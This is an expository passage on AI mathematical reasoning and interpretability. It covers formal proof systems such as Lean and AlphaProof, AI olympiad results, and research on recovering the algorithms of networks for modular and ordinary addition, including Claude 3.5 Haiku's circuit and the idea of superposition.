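These comparisons do not isolate the network's contribution. HAGeo's engine is about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and it can prove that two differently defined points are the same, which AlphaGeometry's engine can't. On the 409 problems, AlphaGeometry also ran with a much narrower search than in its original test. A cleaner experiment would attach AlphaGeometry's network to HAGeo's engine. AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30 of the original problems with several larger language models, but its engine is better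 too, so its score doesn't isolate the network's contribution either. Still, a fast engine with random guesses can match AlphaGeometry's original result, so most of these problems can be solved without a network.

Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solutions instead of 25 because they found a mistake in its published proof for the first problem of 2020. The ninth step assumes that three points lie on one line, which the proof had not established. They suspect a programming error. A deduction engine with sound rules can still produce an invalid proof if the program that applies them has a bug.

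### Lean and AlphaProof

Lean, a general-purpose proof checker for mathematics, guards against this kind of bug. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a separate core program, the kernel, checks it. A faulty tactic can produce a bad record, but the kernel will reject it.

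Take the statement that if *P* and *Q* are both true, then *Q* and *P* are both true. One Lean proof is

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

which takes a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q* and returns them in the opposite order. Another is `intro P Q h; simp [h]`, which assumes the premise, names it *h* and tells Lean to simplify the goal with it. The kernel accepts both.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving in Lean as a game. A position consists of the known facts and the remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. A three-billion-parameter network suggests moves and estimates how many more moves the proof needs, and a search program explores the most promising sequences.

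The network learns mainly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. Every move loses one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a move splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, a proof with two moves followed by branches of three and five moves loses seven points, not ten. This rule encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

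Trial and error on this scale requires far more problems than people have written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations did not match the original problem, but this hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and Lean could check either result. The main training phase used about 80,000 chip-days of computing, equivalent to running 4,000 Google AI chips for 20 days.

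For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past IMO problems outside geometry. Two minutes of search per problem on one chip solved 33% of them, and 12 hours solved 44%. Training on variants, at an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised this to 58%. With this training, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

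At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold.

AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. Experts also translated its problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation would have led it to prove the wrong theorem. Several of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and for these another language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof, which can disprove statements as well as prove them, quickly ruled out most of the wrong ones.

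### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, AI systems scored higher without formal proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each earned full credit on five of the six problems in 2025, enough for gold. Both worked entirely in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into formal statements. Earlier systems had depended heavily on symbolic checking, both to produce training data and to guide the search.

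OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with two of the model's developers, Scientific American presents this as progress against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Hallucination matters more in prose proofs than in Lean, because Lean's kernel rejects an invented step automatically, while a human grader has to find it.

Seven of the 666 contestants at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai had full marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models also did, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and they had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that no person helped the model. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială*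 (2026) reports that the organisers graded both companies' solutions, but both articles quote the companies and not the organisers.

Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. According to unnamed analysts cited by Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude did the grading. This is weaker evidence, because an AI grader may miss a gap in a proof that an experienced human would catch, and Anthropic also made one of the four models.

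### 722 manuscripts

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems often have no known solutions or experienced graders. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

One way around this is to have the model write a formal proof as well. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

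Quartz (2026) reports that these Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step, and takes this to mean that every step is verified. The absence of "sorry" is good evidence but not quite sufficient, because a proof can also rest on an added axiom. For example, while AlphaProof is searching, its software closes unfinished goals with an artificial axiom called "internalSorry". Lean can list the axioms a finished proof depends on, so that list is worth checking too.

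On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Many manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that some results without them could contain errors.

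Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised 14 more. The withdrawals were due to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected the other two. These figures don't give an error rate, because hardly anyone has had time to read the collection. Lean would have rejected an argument that failed because of a wrong sign, so errors of this kind are the strongest reason to distinguish the manuscripts with formal proofs from the rest.

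One manuscript reportedly proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings. The article adds that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, which makes it harder to tell how much guidance the model had.

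Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that its assumptions are reasonable and that the result matters.

### Certified is not the same as understood

A Lean proof is traceable and its symbols are grounded in explicit definitions, yet a mathematician may learn little from it.

The two proofs of "*Q* and *P*" show why. The first contains the idea of swapping the two parts. In the second, the command `simp` finds the argument, and the reader sees only that it worked. Lean can print the full record, but for a research result it can be enormous. AlphaProof's scoring probably favours proofs like the second, because it deducts one point per command, however much work the command does, so explaining an argument in ten steps lowers the score.

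Proofs written in prose can also be hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's verdict on one paper, but OpenAI also had people edit its zeta function paper for readability, which suggests that the model's own version was hard to follow.

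Geometry offers a better case. AlphaGeometry's proofs convert easily into sentences, and a coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems. The proofs can be long, because the program works in more elementary steps than people do, but one still showed readers that a theorem was more general than the problem had required. The translated problem, from 2004, specified that a point was the midpoint of a side, and the program's record of the conditions it had used showed that the proof never needed this. The general version does leave out one detail of the original. Wu's method also uses fixed rules, but its proofs of olympiad problems are long polynomial calculations that give a reader no comparable insight.

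None of these proofs shows how a network found it. AlphaGeometry's proof for the triangle shows that the midpoint works, but not why the language model proposed it. HAGeo's choice needs little explanation, since the program picked a point at random from a short list and it happened to help. OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking for the ten results in August, and in October it released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 groups. These texts may help a reader follow an argument, but like a coding agent's written reasoning, they may not match the computation that produced the argument.

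This gap does not harm correctness, because a network that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is still useful if a checker catches every failure. The pneumonia team had no such checker for its network's advice.

### Fields without a checker

Trinh and colleagues list what AlphaGeometry's method would need in another field:

- a computer implementation of the field's objects and definitions
- a way to generate random starting conditions
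- a symbolic engine that draws valid conclusions from them
- a way to trace each conclusion back to the conditions it needs

This is already difficult elsewhere in mathematics. They name combinatorics as a subject where formal definitions are still at an early stage, and it was also AlphaProof's weakest subject. AlphaProof could not attempt olympiad geometry because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacked the necessary material. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires creating new ones.

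Outside mathematics, the third item is usually missing. A solver can check that a decision follows from a bank's lending rules, but not that Ana will repay. Mathematicians agree on their axioms, so a proof settles the question. In medicine, the premises themselves are uncertain. A system that reasoned validly from "asthmatics are at lower risk" would still have recommended sending asthmatics home.

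The lack of a checker also affects training. Lean rejected AlphaProof's failed attempts within moments, using only computing time, and even mistranslated problems were useful practice. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A hospital can't try out bad recommendations on patients to see what happens.

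In 2025, models reached gold by writing proofs in prose rather than in a formal language, which is the best argument that this obstacle is temporary. But olympiad proofs are unusually easy to grade, because they are short and experts nearly always agree on whether they are correct. Software is the field closest to mathematics, because engineers can state what a program must do and prove that it does so. Hubert and colleagues cite CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, but such proofs have typically taken experts a lot of work.

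## Modular addition: recovering the algorithm of a small network

Where no proof checker can certify a network's output, researchers have tried to recover a readable procedure from the trained network. They can copy the network's behavior or, with more effort, work out from its weights how it produces that behavior.

### Copying a network into a tree

A surrogate needs examples of the network's behaviour, and the network can supply as many as needed. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in the 1990s, uses this to grow a decision tree. In an ordinary tree learner, fewer examples reach each branch as the tree grows. When a branch has too few, TREPAN generates more inputs that would reach it, has the network classify them, and uses the enlarged set to choose the next question.

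Copying a network that plays a game or controls a machine is harder. A single wrong move can lead the copy into a situation that the network never gets into, and records of the network's own games contain no advice for it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, which deals with this as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the move it chose.
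2. Draw a sample of the records, favouring situations in which the worst move would cost the most, and fit a decision tree to it.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
4. Add these to the earlier records and return to step 2. After many rounds, keep the best tree.

The table gives the size of the resulting trees. The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible.

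| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle against a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Atari tree used named variables, such as the ball's position and speed, although the network it copied played from images. An older method that ignores how serious each mistake is needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play equally well.

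Anyone can read the three-node tree, which tests one condition and returns one of two outputs. The larger trees can be traced, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through deep VIPER trees themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also argues that the trees don't offer the best available trade-off between size and performance.

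Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted controllers that a program could verify, and a large tree is still useful for that. For Atari Pong, they calculated how far a situation could change before the tree chose a different move, which took under three seconds per situation. A verification tool for networks, applied to a network trained on the same variables, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

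### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the network, so it counts every disagreement equally. In a ten-move version of an example by Bastani and colleagues, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves it eight steps left and then through a side door to a prize worth 30. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network on nine of the ten moves but walks past the door and wins nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees on only one move but reaches a prize worth 29.5 at the other end.

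Fidelity also depends on which inputs researchers test. The 31-node tree for toy Pong played perfectly in ordinary games, but the solver Z3 searched all the permitted starting positions and found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed. The original network did not fail from that position, so copying introduced the fault. The network may have faults of its own, which the researchers could not check for. They examined the tree's failure, found a region where it chose an obviously bad move, and added one node at the top to correct it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses the toy game.

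Even a readable model that matched all of a network's answers would not reveal the network's method, because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, as networks trained on modular addition do.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to answer the remaining pairs almost perfectly, and the researchers worked out how:

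1. The network turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. This places the numbers around a circle, and the frequency *k* sets the size of the step from one number to the next.
2. It combines the two inputs through the trigonometric identities
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
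3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
4. It does this for five frequencies, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 12, as on a clock, with *k* = 1, so that each step is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the method places 9 at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding error. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and the opposite answer, 8, scores −1.

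Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. But the closest wrong answer is different for each frequency. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

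### Removing parts to test the account

Periodic patterns in the weights could be a side effect of something else, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network to see what changed. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies cut its loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

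They also found that the last part of the network uses only ten directions in the preceding layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, and removing only these ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The fit is less close for individual units. One frequency accounted for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, and replacing those 433 with formulas raised the loss by 3% without affecting accuracy.

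The account also explained why the network succeeded on new pairs so late in training, which no surrogate of the finished network could explain. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new pairs. Thousands of rounds later, its accuracy on new pairs jumped, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Tracking the five frequencies showed that the circular method developed gradually from about round 1,400 and was largely in place by round 9,400. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

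### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. They call the method described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers around a circle, but then takes the point midway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock face, with angles measured as before, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs.

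This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9. The answers should be 10 and 0, but the midpoints are the same. The score for an answer is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and the first factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, and its failures occurred at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. The complete network uses several circles with different weak spots and makes no mistakes.

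A network's design partly determines which method it learns. Attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in the input, can multiply one input by another, as the Clock requires. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the fully accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study left largely unexplained.

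*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for these networks, so whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two algorithms may depend on how detailed the description is. The detail matters when predicting where a network might fail, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

### 45,543 explanations of one tiny network

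The Clock and the Pizza are algorithms from different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has only one correct explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so a program could search it exhaustively.

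One method of explanation begins by finding a circuit, a set of connected units that carries out the computation. The researchers ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to label the units in a circuit with logical operations that matched their activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For example, "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*" both describe XOR correctly but involve different intermediate steps.

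Another method is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate values inside the network. To test a match, researchers change a value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and compare the outputs. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, across 159 different placements of their intermediate values in the network. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one.

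In this example the network is fixed and the question is how it works, whereas with the Florida rule lists the question was which model to use.

Méloux and colleagues concede that they studied toy networks. XOR has only four basic inputs, so many explanations can fit them, whereas an explanation of modular addition has to fit 12,769 pairs. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it is sufficient. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the five frequencies were necessary as well, which is stronger evidence. Still, nobody has shown that larger networks avoid the problem of multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more relaxed view, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it. That may satisfy an engineer, but not an auditor who needs to know the actual reason for a decision.

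### From network to Python

Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

1. Train the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy.
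2. Simplify its weights in ways that do not change its output, for example by rotating the hidden state.
3. Collect the hidden states and look for clusters that stand for whole numbers or bits. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Write a table of how each state and input lead to the next state, and use symbolic regression to find a short formula for the table.
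5. Insert the formulas into a Python program.

For binary addition, MIPS found four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit and the carry. The program it wrote carries the 1 as people do on paper. The researchers then used hand-written annotations to prove the program correct for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code directly from example lists, solved 30. Language models have since become much better at programming, so this comparison is out of date. The goals also differed, because code that a language model writes from examples does not describe any particular network.

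Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the clusters were blurred, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that tracked which number had appeared most often, stored information in continuous values instead of clusters, and MIPS cannot represent continuous values. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so every failure occurred in extracting the algorithm.

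Some of the correct programs were hard to read. One of them, which sums the last five numbers, starts its variables at 198, −10, −2, 482 and 1 and updates them with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. A reader would struggle to see that it adds five numbers. When the simplification step worked better, the program for the same task just stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Decompiling transformers

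MIPS was built for recurrent networks, but most language models are transformers. For transformers, researchers often use RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer's layers. A typical instruction selects positions in a text and copies or averages what they contain. To reverse a word, a RASP program selects, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and copies its letter.

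At first, researchers mostly translated in the easy direction, from program to network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a compiler that turns any RASP program into a transformer, so researchers already know the transformer's algorithm. Other researchers restricted a transformer during training so that its weights always corresponded to a valid program.

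*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts instead from transformers trained in the usual way. Attention in these networks mostly spreads its weight over many positions rather than one, so the method translates them into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that can express this. The number of lines in a literal translation can grow exponentially because information can take so many paths through the layers. The method therefore removes the paths that have little effect on the output and simplifies the rest.

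The paper also shows why the choice of test inputs matters. A program could match a transformer on texts of the length the transformer was trained on, but differ from it on longer ones. Such a program would not help explain why the transformer fails on long texts, so the researchers also wanted a match on those texts.

### A longer way to add

Written out in full, the Clock is a much worse description of modular addition than "add and take the remainder". With five frequencies and 113 possible answers, adding two numbers takes 1,150 multiplications after looking up the sines and cosines, so the ordinary rule is better for anyone who only wants the answer.

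MIPS produced the ordinary rule for a running total modulo 3, `(b+a)%3`. But its formula search could use the remainder operation and looked for the shortest formula that fitted the table of states. This formula describes how the state changes from one step to the next, but the network's layers may calculate that change in a much more roundabout way. MIPS failed on the same task modulo 4 to 8. The hidden state of the smallest network it found had one number for modulo 3 and 67 for modulo 8.

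Whether an algorithm looks readable also depends on the terms used to describe it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore only requires adding their exponents, since 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents on a circle.

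Mathematicians had worked out the theory of both operations long before anyone trained these networks, so the researchers could recognise parts of that theory in them. Someone examining a network that predicts loan defaults has no comparable theory to look for.

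## Ordinary addition in a large language model: why its method is hard to write as rules

Unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, a large language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses the same weights to translate, write code and answer questions. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the calculation in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce, that appears to stand for one property. Haiku gets to 95 along paths that run side by side:

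1. Early features register the two numbers, some exactly and some roughly, such as "ends in 6", "ends in 9" and "about 36".
2. On one path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates another for "the sum is about 92".
3. On another path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
4. Later features combine the results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

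A path of medium precision also contributes. The features that join the two inputs work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the network needs some such step. A unit adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one unit had to detect every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together these two pairs contain the same contributions as the wrong pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both right pairs pass the threshold, at least one wrong pair must too.

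To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. The last-digit path broke down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as if both last digits had been 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the account is only approximately right.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace of that conversation contained the same features as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate adjustment of its weights. Rules based on the model's description would therefore add correctly but would not show how the model adds.

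The same features also work outside sums. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and the next number was the minute it ended, 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year, 1995. Replacing it with the "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998. A complete rule for this feature would have to state when two numbers in a text need adding, and the researchers don't yet know how the model detects this.

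### Heuristics or circles

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed a similar explanation, which they call a "bag of heuristics", for four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. For 226 − 68, several unrelated neurons of this kind each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

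The researchers first located the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. With everything else held at its average activity, these parts kept 96% of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly. This showed where the calculation happens but not how it works. The researchers then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, and a program matched 91% of them to at least one type of heuristic, such as "the first number is even". Finally, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic should affect fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less.

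The 91% is therefore a share of the important neurons, not of the model's behaviour. People also wrote the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge may impose human categories on the model.

The model's mistakes show why the neurons would make a poor rule list. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected errors where too few heuristics applied. In the wrong answers, the neurons pushed slightly less strongly for the correct answer. A list that gave each neuron's condition and conclusion but not its strength would not predict these errors.

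Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent and add numbers. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model places each number on a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In their account, the model then adds by turning the circles, as in the Clock method that small networks use for modular addition.

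To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, where each step of 1 is 36 degrees, 36 is placed at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their angles add up to 540, which is the same as 180, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each step is only 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4, which add up to 342, the position of 95. An error of 10 degrees would shift the result by almost 3 on this circle but would leave the last digit unchanged on the circle that repeats every 10. The circles can therefore supply the same information as Haiku's two main paths, a rough size and an exact last digit.

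To test the idea, the researchers gave GPT-J a different sum, such as 20 + 59, and replaced its activations for 20 with only the helix for 36. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for 95 about 86% as much as inserting the full activations for 36. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also reports that GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems with only 1% of its neurons working normally, and that trigonometric formulas for those neurons did about 75% as well as their actual values. If both figures apply to the same problems, the formulas account for roughly 60% of the right answers.

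Kantamneni and Tegmark expected the model to combine the circles using the same identities as the modular addition networks, but they could not find that step. The helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they suggest that the circles may be only one of several methods a model uses.

A later study of that model, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), partly reconciles the two accounts. It tested the model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary decimal addition, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle of 12, which it could simply rotate. When the researchers moved the intermediate result from a month question into a plain sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in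 over 60% of cases, and it never named a month.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. The neurons fall into separate groups, each handling a circle with a different period. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain last digit looks like a heuristic on its own but like part of a circle when viewed with its group, so both accounts may be partial descriptions of one mechanism. The circles still describe the model only loosely. To control its answers through them, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. Ameisen and colleagues also found features in Haiku that no set of circles describes, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

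A general language model's method for addition is hard to write as rules because arithmetic has to share its units with everything else the model has learned. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) were able to work out the algorithms of a small transformer trained only to add six-digit numbers. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which reused them when it learned subtraction.

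### More features than units

A network with two units can show the problem. Each state of the network is a point on a plane, where the first unit's activity gives the horizontal position and the second unit's gives the vertical. If the first unit stood for "even" and the second for "large", both could be labelled. But the network can also place "even" at (0.71, 0.71) and "large" at (0.71, −0.71), so that the first unit's activity is 0.71 for either property. This is a distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent several concepts. The two directions are still perpendicular, so rotating the picture by 45 degrees would give each property its own axis again.

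No rotation can do that once there are more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Five features could point in directions 72 degrees apart:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check whether a feature is present, the network multiplies each activation by the feature's corresponding number and adds the two results. If only A is present, A scores 1, B and E score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only A. But if B and E are both present, their activations add up to (0.62, 0). A then scores 0.62 and B and E score 0.19 each, so the network wrongly detects A and misses B and E. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. This is often true in text. For example, few sentences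 both cite a chemistry journal and describe a football match.

The arrangement becomes far more efficient in larger networks. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. We can see why by choosing directions at random, with each of the *n* coordinates set to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The overlap between two such directions is the share of coordinates that agree minus the share that disagree. When *n* is large, both shares are almost certain to be close to half, like the shares of heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses, so the overlap is close to zero. The chance that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2*e*^(−*n*ε²/2).

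Among *N* directions there are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is less than *N*²*e*^(−*n*ε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, a suitable set of directions must exist, which is true up to

*N* = *e*^(*n*ε²/4)

The number of directions grows exponentially with *n*. GPT-J's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions. If directions may be up to about 6 degrees from perpendicular (ε = 0.1), the formula gives a lower bound of about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this bound, to about 780 million. A network may not be able to use them all, because many small overlaps can add up to a large error.

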